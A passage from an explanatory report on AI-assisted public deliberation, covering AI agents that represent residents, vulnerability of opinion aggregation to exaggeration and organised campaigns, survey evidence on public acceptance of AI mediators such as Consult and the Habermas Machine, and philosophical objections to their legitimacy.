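None of these factors is a good reason for someone to have more say. A resident who can pay for a better model, or who knows to ask for a stubborn agent, would gain at the expense of neighbours with the same stake in the decision. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use at any point, but they haven't tested this. Organisers could also give everyone the same model, cap the length of messages and randomise the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to control, because some people do feel more strongly than others and their agents should be able to convey that.

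#### Would people rather speak for themselves?

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most preferred taking part themselves. Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for direct participation, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

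Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of one satisfaction questionnaire, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct participation scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives 58% when people compared the three processes directly and 40% for the ratings they gave during the processes. The fairness result is more robust because agents and direct participation didn't differ significantly.

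The study used "direct participation" to mean talking to four AI systems. Nobody deliberated with another person, so the study can't show how much of the value of a real assembly an agent would recover. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they hadn't taken part in such a discussion during the study.

Participants also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4. This suggests a drawback of delegation that satisfaction scores don't measure. People may never have to think about the counterarguments if their agent receives them instead.

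Participants whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves. One participant with a milder agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". Stubborn agents both please their owners and win more, so users who learn this have a strong reason to ask for one. As everyone did the same, the advantage would shrink and the discussion might get worse for all of them. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

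### Exaggeration and organised campaigns

Participants who understand how a system combines opinions may try to exploit it, for example by exaggerating. Anthis and colleagues tested this by telling some agents to overstate their preferred figures relative to the group's draft. These agents had more influence than agents that gave no figures, but less than agents that stated their true figures. However, the agents were simulated people and could not learn from earlier rounds. A language model also wrote the compromise, so the finding may not apply to a system that uses a fixed formula.

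Incentives are easier to work out when a formula combines people's proposals. Suppose five neighbours propose spending 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of a street budget on crossings. The average and the median are both 40%. If the neighbour who wants 60% asks for 100% instead, the average rises to 48% but the median stays at 40%. Exaggeration is therefore less likely to shift the result when the group takes the median of a single number. With a whole budget, however, the medians for separate items may not add up to 100%, and rescaling them gives people a new reason to misstate what they want.

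With rankings, voters also gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can still rank a popular rival to their favourite last to hurt its chances. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win, every ranking rule in which no single voter dictates the result will sometimes reward a dishonest ballot. The Schulze method's independence of clones helps keep near-identical statements from distorting the result, but it doesn't limit the influence of adding many near-identical voters.

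Coordinated submissions are a harder problem than a single extreme answer, which a median can withstand, because a campaign may supply more than half of the answers. A slate of statements that guarantees proportional representation is vulnerable to duplicate accounts, since 20 accounts out of 100 get the same representation whether they belong to 20 residents or to one person with 20 email addresses. Requiring support from several opinion groups, as some uses of Polis do, makes it harder for one camp to win by numbers alone, although campaigners could get around this by voting like members of another group.

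Most of the defence against organised campaigns has to come before responses are aggregated. Selecting participants by lottery makes it hard for a campaign to get its supporters included, and checking identities limits each person to one response. Where anyone can respond, officials can group campaign letters and report them separately, as the water commission did. Campaigns also have less effect on a summary that gives each reason once, with a count, than on one that allots space by volume, because a thousand copies of a letter change the count but not the amount of text.

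There is almost no direct evidence on which of these methods is most robust in AI-assisted deliberation. Organisers can gather some themselves by adding fake responses to a copy of their data. They might rewrite one letter in 50 different ways, or make one opinion five times longer and more extreme, and then measure how much the summary or group statement changes.

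## Do participants and the public accept the process?

Residents may refuse to use a system or reject its results even if it writes fair summaries and withstands every organised campaign. Researchers measure perceived legitimacy in four main ways, which involve different people at different times.

| Measure | Who can answer | When | What a good score can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to take part | Anyone who might be invited | Before | People who express interest but never turn up |
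| Trust in the process | Anyone | Before or after | Trust in the organiser, whatever the process |
| Sense of being heard | Contributors | After | Contributions that changed nothing |
| Acceptance of an unwelcome result | People who wanted a different decision | After the decision | Losers who don't care much about the issue |

The measures can give different results for the same process. Suppose the council closes the high street to cars after an AI-assisted consultation. A man whose mother can't walk far may feel heard because the summary included his point, but still reject the closure. A supporter may feel that nobody read her letter, but accept the result because it's the one she wanted. Another resident may refuse to write to an AI system, but accept the decision because neighbours he trusts took part.

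Any of these scores also needs to be compared with scores from a process that doesn't use AI. People's confidence that they can take part and be heard is the strongest driver of trust in government, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), but that confidence is already low. In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. If a council finds that only a third of residents feel heard after using an AI system, the AI may have made no difference.

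### The AI penalty

The most detailed evidence on how the public reacts to the idea of AI in deliberation comes from a February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults in Germany, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025). The survey used quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12, such as selecting participants or translating. The descriptions randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality through five statements, for example that it would ensure a fair discussion.

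Attributing a task to AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29 points. Quality ratings varied less between people, so the effect on quality is larger in standard deviations (0.22 compared with 0.15). The share of ratings above the midpoint fell from 47.4% to 40.0% for willingness and from 56.9% to 47.5% for quality. People who were one point more interested in politics on a seven-point scale were 0.13 points more willing to take part, so the drop in willingness is as large as the average difference between people 2.3 points apart in political interest.

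Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises participants' contributions, highlights or maps their arguments, or aggregates their opinions. Researchers tend to consider these the most promising uses of AI in deliberation, and Consult and the Habermas Machine both use AI in this way. For fact-checking, respondents rated AI about the same as people.

At the end of the survey, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI version to explain why. Of these, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. A language model sorted the answers into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

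Several features of the design could make the penalty look larger than it would be in practice. Everyone saw both AI and human versions, which encouraged a comparison that someone who received a single invitation wouldn't make. The descriptions also presented human moderators as freely available. Residents might feel differently if the alternative to an AI summary were an assembly with room for only 50 people, or responses that officials would take months to read. Respondents also stated their interest without having to give up any time to take part.

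The survey could also understate the penalty, because each description gave AI a single task, whereas a resident invited to use an AI mediator would learn that AI does nearly everything. The survey is almost two years old, and attitudes may have moved in either direction since.

### Who stays away

The penalty varied with people's views of AI but not with their attitude to technology in general. It was larger among those who saw AI as a risk to society and smaller among those who saw benefits, used AI more often or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. The published estimates imply a penalty of about 0.47 points for someone whose concern about AI's risks is one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 points for someone equally far below. The penalty differed by only 0.18 points between people who never use AI and those who use it very often, and this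 may be because people who already liked AI use it more.

Sceptics could therefore be underrepresented in the process. Suppose half of a town's residents are wary of AI and half are comfortable with it, and 47% of each group would join a discussion with a human moderator. With an AI moderator, those shares might fall to 34% of the wary and 46% of the comfortable, for an average of 40%, as in the German survey. The wary would then make up about 42.5% of the volunteers instead of 50%.

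An imbalance of this size may not matter much when the question is whether to close a high street, but it would matter for a question about AI in schools or facial recognition, because the missing people probably hold different views on the issue. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no significant relationship between willingness to take part and income or education, and describe the divide over AI as cutting across the usual social lines. A lottery that balances age, gender and education could therefore still produce an assembly with too few sceptics, and organisers wouldn't notice the problem by checking demographics.

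Organisers can ask about attitudes to AI on the recruitment form and balance the sample on the answers. They can also offer a route without AI, such as a human interviewer or a paper form, and record how many people choose it. Neither remedy would help if people discard the invitation because it mentions AI, so organisers also need to know how many people declined and, if possible, why.

### Surveys in other countries

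A later study suggests that the penalty isn't limited to Germany, although the study was about election campaigns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. In both countries, people judged an AI chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy than a human campaigner. They also thought worse of the organisation behind the chatbot and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

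Willingness to take part was the only one of six outcomes without a consistent AI penalty, perhaps because people have little interest in talking to campaigners of any kind. A council may therefore need to measure more than turnout, since residents might take part in an AI-assisted consultation and still think less of the council for using it.

People's acceptance of AI in community decisions depends on the role it plays. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries on the subject. Asked how they would prefer to make such decisions, 49.7% chose to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would let one attend a meeting in their place. While 38% supported using AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, 13.5% would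 base new policy or rules on that common ground.

Support seems to drop as the AI's output gets closer to the decision. Organisers might therefore meet less resistance if they present a group statement as a draft for members to change rather than as the group's conclusion.

In most of the areas CIP asked about, more people preferred help from AI than from humans. On how to spend local taxes, for instance, 47.8% preferred AI and 28.0% preferred humans. This looks like the opposite of the German result. One explanation is that CIP asked about AI that assists an individual, whereas the German study mostly described AI managing the discussion for everyone. CIP also recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and two-thirds of its participants were under 35, so its sample probably included fewer people who are uneasy about technology.

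#### A considered verdict on Consult

Respondents to these surveys were reacting to descriptions of a sentence or two. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports better-informed views of a real system, Consult. In May and June 2025, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran 18 small-group sessions in which 144 people learned how Consult works, heard about its risks and safeguards, and discussed whether the government should use it.

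At the end, 60% felt positive about the use of Consult and 18% felt negative, and 67% expected it to benefit consultations. They were much less concerned about its risks than about those of AI tools in general. They liked that it performs a limited task and that officials remain in charge. They were less sure that the risks were under control, with 42% comfortable with the level of risk and 34% not, a difference that could be due to chance with only 144 people. More than three-quarters still worried about somebody manipulating the model after hearing what its developers planned to do about it. Some doubted that Consult could handle slang, sarcasm or strong emotion.

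Nesta ran the sessions with the government unit that built Consult, and participants never used the tool or compared their own words with its summary of them. Dissatisfaction with existing consultations may also have increased support, since 43% were unhappy with the current process and only 27% were satisfied. Still, the result suggests that a concrete explanation of a limited task can persuade many people who distrust AI in general to accept its use.

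Their approval came with conditions. When asked to pick up to three safeguards that mattered most, 85% of participants chose human oversight. They also wanted officials to check more responses when the subject was sensitive. Participants might accept the government's plan to stop checking every response if officials still check a large enough sample, but the 60% doesn't show support for a version with weaker checks than the one they discussed.

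### Why users give better ratings

People who have used these systems are mostly positive about them. Participants in the Habermas Machine's groups preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and they often said they liked the process and had learned about the issue, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* Gelauff and colleagues report that satisfaction on Stanford's deliberation platform was similar to satisfaction at in-person events on comparable topics.

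The Stanford result is weak evidence about conversational AI, because no chatbot takes part in the discussion. It also comes from comparing separate events. Researchers have since run trials in Finland and Nepal that randomly assigned people to different formats. In Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in video calls with a human moderator and in face-to-face meetings. This is useful evidence that the formats affect opinion similarly, but not that people accept them equally.

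People who have used a system may rate it highly because using it improved their opinion, or because people who dislike AI never try it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. It measured attitudes to AI facilitators before and after participants used one. In the first of two studies, satisfaction with the facilitator averaged 4.20 out of 5, but attitudes had already averaged 4.10 beforehand and rose by an average of only 0.09 points. In the second study, the average rise was 0.08. Individual scores often changed by much more, but the rises and falls almost cancelled out. Anyone who saw only the later ratings would have greatly overestimated how much using the facilitator improved attitudes.

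This doesn't rule out an effect of experience, because people who start at 4.10 have little room to become more enthusiastic, and the questions before and after were not identical. Sceptics might change their minds much more, but the study evidently included few of them. By contrast, the Germans in the penalty survey rated AI's benefits to society at 3.76 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint.

Satisfaction ratings can also be high with or without an AI facilitator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, participants rated how far they felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two AI facilitators. Satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. The AI made little difference to participants' experience by these measures, but a council that tested only the AI version could easily have credited it with the high ratings.

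People are less likely to answer out of politeness when a question makes them choose between options. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) asked participants whether they would want a human facilitator, an AI facilitator or none if they did the task again. When Anthis and colleagues let people try three processes, most preferred taking part themselves to having an AI agent speak for them, even though they gave the agents reasonable ratings.

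Acceptance also depends on a system's design, which a survey about "AI tools" can't capture. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated a group-level facilitator higher than an individual-level one on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference, 0.44 standard deviations, was in how much the facilitator felt like a collaborator. That is about three times the AI penalty for willingness, although the two effects come from different kinds of study. A bad experience with one system may therefore be a poor guide to how people would receive another.

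There is little evidence of what people do when something is at stake. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, where a candidate stood for election as an "AI mayor". Support fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022. This suggests we shouldn't assume that people get used to AI in government over time, although voters were judging a particular candidate, and handing a town to an AI is a far bigger step than letting one summarise letters.

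A council could tell a random half of the residents it invites that an AI will draft the group statements and the other half that a person will, provided it then runs both versions as described. Comparing how many people accept, how many attend and how they rate the process afterwards would separate the effect of the invitation from the effect of taking part. Asking everyone's view of AI on the reply form would show whether sceptics who attend become more favourable towards it.

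### Does disclosure put people off?

Experiments with labels suggest that organisers have less to gain from playing down the use of AI than the AI penalty implies. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy arguments with an AI label, a human label and no label, and found that the AI label didn't make them less persuasive. However, the label described the source as an "expert AI model", which may have reassured readers. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

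The discussion bot that Vuk and colleagues tested is a closer parallel. It made people feel less well represented whether or not its label mentioned AI, so disclosure apparently didn't cause that feeling.

These results don't contradict the German survey, because all the participants had already agreed to take part in a study. A label may have little effect on people in the middle of a task and still deter others from starting one. None of the experiments measured whether people accept a collective decision. Learning from a label who read their consultation letters could matter to people much more than learning who wrote a persuasive message.

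### When the decision goes against people

People are easily satisfied when they get what they want. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, meaning people's willingness to accept decisions they opposed. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. The system told every participant that the majority had decided the other way, regardless of their vote.

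The experiment varied whether participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views on work, and whether they saw a display of other people before learning the result. The display showed each interviewee as a figure, positioned by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw it had to open three profiles, chosen to cover low, medium and high support, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear them in that person's own voice.

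| | Saw the display | Didn't see the display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. An effect of 0.71 means that about three-quarters of those who saw the display would trust the process more than the median person who didn't. Participants' support for the proposals hardly changed, so greater agreement with the result doesn't explain the rise in trust.

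The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it weakened the display's effect on trust. In Fulay and colleagues' statistical model, the display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had no interview, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had one. With such small groups, an effect of 0.18 can't be distinguished from zero.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and took defeat harder. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for organisers, because asking more of participants might make losing worse for them. However, the researchers invited the interviewees back after a week and recruited new people for the groups without an interview. People who record their voice for 45 minutes and then return may differ from people who didn't have to. The interaction is also one of many results in the paper and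 only just significant (p = 0.04), although the effects on learning, respect and connection are in the same direction.

#### What produced the trust

Participants who had neither an interview nor a display voted and then read that they had lost and that the majority had decided, with little other explanation. One called the process "so impersonal", and another said that a percentage would have made the result more believable. Because they were told so little, almost any information might have increased their trust. A fairer comparison would give these participants a plain page with the vote totals and the main arguments on each side.

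The display also combined the spread of opinion, the participant's own position, other people's stories and voices, and questions that prompted reflection. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. In later interviews, participants often mentioned the voices, but people who listened to more audio didn't score consistently higher across the measures.

It isn't clear how much AI contributed to this result. Models conducted the interviews, predicted support and selected the excerpts, but participants heard other people describing their lives. A human editor could have chosen three recordings for each proposal. AI mainly reduced the time and labour needed, with more than 90 interviews conducted in two days. Organisers should perhaps let people on the losing side hear from those on the other side, whether a person or a model selects the recordings.

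Willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, rose by 0.34 standard deviations with the display. That is about half the effect on trust, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The decisions were staged, so participants never had to abide by them, and no one's wages or job prospects depended on them. The shopkeeper, by contrast, would have to live with the high street closure. No participants got their way, so the study also can't show whether the display brings losers' trust closer to winners'.

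To make each defeat believable, Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles to display so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw profiles of people who mostly opposed it, and opponents saw profiles of people who mostly supported it. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but decided they must be real after hearing their own recording among the profiles.

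## Is acceptance enough for legitimacy?

Suppose the five neighbours use an AI mediator to discuss the high street. All five rate the group statement at 6 or 7 out of 7 and call the process fair. A month later, an engineer finds that a software fault dropped two members' opinions before the simulated vote. Among the three members counted, statement P beat statement Q by 2 to 1. Both missing members would have preferred Q, so Q would have won by 3 to 2 if the system had counted everyone. Nobody complained, because the system showed the group only the winner.

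The process had perceived legitimacy, but two members accepted the result because the organiser had falsely told them that every view would count equally. A satisfaction survey would probably not reveal this fault. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statement less than the others did, but the difference was too small for any one person to notice.

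Even if P would have won anyway, many people would say that the organiser had wronged the two members, though someone who judges a process only by its results would have no objection. Normative legitimacy therefore seems to depend partly on how a group reaches its result. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* describes a theory on which laws have "the moral authority to command obedience" only if they come from public, inclusive deliberation among free and equal people. That definition doesn't mention acceptance, but acceptance is still useful evidence of legitimacy because people often notice when a process treats them unfairly. It is better evidence if they would still accept the result after learning how the system produced it.

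An engineer can repair the fault. Critics of AI mediation mostly object to things that would remain if the software worked perfectly.

### Private opinions and public reasons

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, compares the design of the Habermas Machine with the theory of the philosopher it is named after. The central argument goes like this:

1. Deliberation makes a decision legitimate because people give one another reasons and answer them.
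2. Members of a Habermas Machine group write and rate texts in private and never reply to one another.
3. The group statement therefore lacks the legitimacy that deliberation would give it, however many members endorse it.

Some participants do change their minds, but Palomo Hernández attributes this to the machine proposing a text it predicts they will accept, rather than to argument. Deliberation should also give people room to consider what they ought to want, but the machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them.

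The best reply is that reasons can reach people through the text. If the shopkeeper's point about deliveries appears in the first statement, a supporter of closure can respond to it in a critique, and the revision can take account of both. Groups preferred revisions that used their critiques, so the content evidently reached them. But another experiment supports Palomo Hernández: the mediated procedure brought people closer together, while reading one another's opinions directly did not. If the reasons themselves had been persuasive, reading them first-hand should have had some effect. Perhaps a mediator makes reasons easier to understand by organising them, but the experiments can't show whether that is why opinions changed.

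Privacy also has advantages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that people may be more candid when they don't have to worry about what the rest of the group thinks of them. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, by contrast, argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a position. An organiser could get some of both benefits by having members write in private, then talk, then vote.

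The objection does show that "deliberation" is the wrong word for a process that takes place entirely in private. Landemore agrees, although she favours using AI. An AI synthesis of people's written opinions, including the kind DeepMind was developing, could give a far richer picture than a poll. But it lacks the exchange of reasons that is supposed to make laws legitimate, so she would treat it as a possible starting point for deliberation, not a substitute.

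### Can a machine give someone a hearing?

In the draft paper *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) imagines an ideal AI deliberator that is publicly owned, free to use and at least as good at discussion as a person, which sets aside complaints about today's technology. Pressly argues that it would still be an inadequate partner in democratic deliberation. Citizens who deliberate as equals could have been in each other's position and will all live under the laws they make, whereas a machine has no such stake and nobody can punish it for breaking those laws. Pressly also points out that users can close the app when the conversation becomes unpleasant, but can't do the same with a neighbour.

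*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Habermas's theory. It argues that chatbots aren't full participants because they adapt to what users write but don't reflect on their own norms and revise them.

A defender can accept all of this and reply that a mediator only passes messages between partners, much as an interpreter does, and an interpreter doesn't need to be a fellow citizen. Pressly accepts that AI may be valuable for collecting and analysing what citizens say, and objects mainly to AI that takes part in the discussion. The objection is therefore a greater problem for Habermolt, where agents do the arguing, than for a tool that sorts consultation responses.

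This reply works only if a person reads the summary. An official who reads it and responds has given people a hearing of a kind. If one model sorts the letters, another drafts the report, and the official copies the report's conclusion into a decision, nobody has listened to the residents. Older arrangements were often not much better, since a contractor read the letters and the minister saw a digest, but the contractor could still decide that a letter was important enough to pass on.

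Pressly's second argument is that even AI used only for help or practice could change people's habits. People who get used to a patient, articulate machine may become worse at judging arguments and less tolerant of fellow citizens who are slow, rude or confused. Pressly cites a study in which students who used a language model to write essays became less inclined to question its output. But writing an essay is different from deliberating, and in the closest evidence from deliberation, a study by Li and colleagues, groups had somewhat better discussions after reflecting with a chatbot. That study can't show what years of use would do, because it tested only one short session. Pressly recommends caution because such habits would be hard to reverse.

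### Understanding a result well enough to challenge it

People affected by a decision should be able to find out how it was made and challenge it. Nobody can trace how a model with billions of parameters turned five opinions into a particular sentence. If a proper challenge requires that understanding, the people affected can't make one.

Palomo Hernández draws two requirements from Habermas's work. Reflexivity means people can dispute anything, including the procedure. Fallibility means every result stays open to later challenge. On this reading, the Habermas Machine meets neither requirement, because its designers fixed the procedure and treat the final statement as the end of the process.

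The premise that people need to understand every step is weak. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* opens with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Critics asked whether the old formula discriminated against elderly people and ignored medical urgency, and experts, patients and advocates then worked out a new one with ten variables. Patients could argue that a formula was unfair without knowing how to fit a statistical model. But the process took 20 years, which shows how hard such challenges are, and a formula with ten known variables is much easier to dispute than a reward model.

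Organisers can still reveal much about a mediator, including the candidate statements, each member's predicted ranking and the voting rule. If the system had shown each member their own predicted ranking, the two neighbours whose opinions went missing would have spotted the fault immediately and could have challenged the result without knowing anything about parameters.

On fallibility, the same essay describes the machine's statements as proposals that people may criticise, refine or reject. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, but an organiser could allow more rounds or let members reopen a question later. Being able to object achieves little unless somebody has a duty to respond, and it is up to the council, not the software, to assign that duty.

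### When agreement hides a conflict

Closing the high street would help some residents and hurt others, and the council should know this before it decides. A mediator that selects drafts for endorsement will return the most widely acceptable text it can find, even if the two sides want incompatible things. Readers may then assume the conflict is over. The CACM article warns that such a system could become a "consensus machine".

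Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine fails unless it produces an agreement, whereas a discussion can succeed by making clear that people disagree. Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine's name rests on a misreading. Tessler and colleagues credited Habermas with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate in ideal conditions. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas thought that speakers must be open to agreement, not that they must reach it, and in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable". Pressly sees value even in discussions that make no progress, because they teach people to tolerate one another.

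The Habermas Machine's researchers have a broader idea of common ground than this criticism suggests. It can be a list of what the group agrees and disagrees about, which sets the agenda for further discussion. It can also mean that people accept an outcome because the process was fair, even though they still think the outcome is wrong. All five neighbours could endorse the sentence "We agree that shops need deliveries, and we disagree about closing the street." It is not known whether a system tuned for endorsement would choose that sentence or one that leaves out the disagreement. Organisers can reduce that risk by publishing the number of people on each side next to the group statement and by letting members vote to have no common statement.

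These changes won't satisfy people who think agreement is the wrong goal. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, for example, treats conflict as a permanent part of politics. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and selection by lottery, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. On that view, a traders' association that will still exist next year may matter more than a text that five people endorse once. Palomo Hernández likewise objects that the Habermas Machine has no role for organised groups that connect a small discussion to the wider public.

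### Who controls the settings?

The people who configure a mediator can influence its results by choosing the question, the training data, the instructions and the voting rule. Residents didn't elect these people and can't remove them. Even if the people in charge mean well, residents depend on their goodwill, and critics regard that dependence as illegitimate in itself.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, researchers wrote sample questions, a language model generated more, and the researchers removed any they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández points out that the published papers don't define "extremist" or "offensive". One sample question asked whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations", and the word "further" can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot. Choosing questions this way conflicts with the political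 scientist Robert Dahl's standard that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda.

Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the example has limits. Generating questions isn't part of the mediator's role, and the same system could work with questions that residents choose. Palomo Hernández also suggests that Google benefits from research that makes AI look beneficial to society, but gives no evidence that this interest affected the design.

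In human-run processes, whoever writes an assembly's briefing or picks its experts has similar power to influence the outcome, and may leave no record of how they made those choices. If an organiser publishes an AI mediator's settings, outsiders can run the same responses with different settings to see what changes, whereas nobody can repeat a meeting led by a human facilitator.

However, software can spread one person's choice much further. A biased contractor might affect a handful of consultations, but one bad setting could affect every British government consultation if a single tool handled them all. Publishing the settings achieves little if nobody outside the supplier can assess them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly. If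 participants wrongly believe the system is objective, as Cohen and Kugelberg fear, they won't think to ask who chose the settings.

### The case for using AI anyway

Critics compare AI mediation with ideal deliberation, while its defenders compare it with what happens now. Landemore points out that deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so a small group, usually of elected representatives, has to discuss laws on everyone else's behalf. Informal public debate doesn't make up for most people's exclusion from these discussions, because powerful people have more influence over it and others never get a chance to speak.

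Landemore proposes giving up the ideal of everyone taking part in one discussion and settling for an approximation. In one version, large numbers of people would work on different parts of a question while algorithms handled the complexity. In the other, many assemblies with rotating members chosen by lottery would consider the full range of views. Landemore uses France's 2019 Great National Debate, which tried to involve millions of citizens over two months without much technology, as a test case for where AI could have helped. The published chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, answers its title question with "a qualified yes".

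Landemore also considers using AI to predict what a fully inclusive deliberation would conclude. The resulting policies might be good enough to outweigh concerns about legitimacy, but only up to a point. The high street example shows why there should be a limit. A model might correctly predict that the neighbours would settle on closing the street between eleven and four, but they would have had no part in the decision.

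Human mediators and civil servants are also opaque and biased. A civil servant may be unable to explain why one letter seemed more important than another, and coders often disagree about what the same response means. The Habermas Machine's researchers add that a policy can affect far more people than the few who discussed it. If a face-to-face meeting builds trust among 50 members but excludes everyone else, the effect on those excluded should count too. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows whether a proposal can last without the trust that people build in person.

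This comparison justifies less than it may seem to. Summarising the same 2,000 responses faster doesn't include anyone new. A cheap AI process could also replace a citizens' assembly instead of a consultation that officials barely read, which might leave residents with less deliberation than before. Palomo Hernández argues that adding people isn't enough if they no longer exchange reasons, and that using the Habermas Machine would mean lowering the standard for deliberation to a minimum. This criticism applies less to Landemore's proposals because participants would still deliberate.

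### Advice needs less justification than a decision

Legitimacy, in Landemore's sense, concerns the authority to command obedience, and a summary is not binding by itself. An official who receives it as advice can check it against the responses, reject its conclusions and answer to the public for the decision. If a group statement automatically becomes policy, all of that authority has to come from the process that produced it, and the objections about being heard and being able to challenge the result apply in full.

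Habermas's own model of public life supports this kind of distinction. As Landemore explains it, the model has two tracks. In the first, parliaments, courts and government agencies make binding decisions and have to justify them through argument. In the second, looser public discussion in the media, associations and everyday life produces ideas and sets the agenda. An advisory AI text belongs in the second track, so it can meet a lower standard as long as a formal body still debates the matter. The standard can't be too low, because a summary that omits the two opponents of closure could keep their concerns off the council's agenda before any formal debate begins.

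Advice can also become binding in practice. An official with 50,000 responses, one AI summary and a week to decide has no realistic way to disagree with the summary. A use is therefore advisory only if the official has the time to examine the responses and the authority to depart from the summary. If no official has ever departed from one, the organiser should find out why.

### What could change a critic's mind?

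Each objection combines a factual question, a design problem and a disagreement about values.

| Objection | What evidence could settle | What design could improve | What would remain a matter of principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members don't answer one another | Whether they can state one another's reasons afterwards | A conversation before the vote | Whether people must exchange reasons directly |
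| People need a hearing from other people | Whether regular users become less tolerant or worse at judging arguments | An official who reads some responses in full and replies publicly | Whether a machine can do any of the listening |
| Residents can't challenge the result | Whether participants notice errors that researchers insert | Visible predictions and a right of appeal | How much of the system people are entitled to understand |
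| Agreement hides conflict | Whether readers underestimate how divided the group is | A published count and the option of no statement | Whether politics should aim at agreement |
| Designers have unaccountable power | How much the result changes with different settings | Public control of the settings and independent checks | Whether a private company should have this role at all |

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, makes a related distinction about judges and legislators who use AI to write opinions and laws. Avery calls transparency, accuracy and accountability "easy" problems because people can at least imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether law that AI has written or substantially shaped can have the same normative legitimacy as law made by people. Most of the problems in the second and third columns of the table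 are easy in this sense, although some would take years of work.

Design could help most with making results open to challenge and conflicts visible, because organisers only have to publish information that already exists. Evidence matters most for the claim that AI weakens people's civic abilities, which is a prediction about behaviour. No satisfaction score could refute the belief that only a person can give someone a hearing, and a critic who holds it can admit without contradiction that the machine writes better statements.

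Such a critic might accept AI for sorting letters that an official will read and answer, but reject it for a binding vote. People who disagree in principle can agree on a particular use. Palomo Hernández argues that the design and use of such tools should itself be a democratic decision. A council would then ask residents what role they will allow an AI mediator before buying one, and give those who object a way to take part without it.

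## Designing an evaluation before a system is used

Residents need evidence of how well an AI system works before they can sensibly accept or refuse it. Organisers often collect too little, even for processes run entirely by people. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) report that the most common form of evaluation was self-reporting by members, at 67%, and that only 7% of processes had an independent evaluation. The guidelines recommend planning the evaluation at the same time as the process.

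For an AI system, the plan can follow seven steps:

1. State the claim to test and the intended use.
2. Choose what to compare the system with.
3. Choose the participants, and work out how many the test needs.
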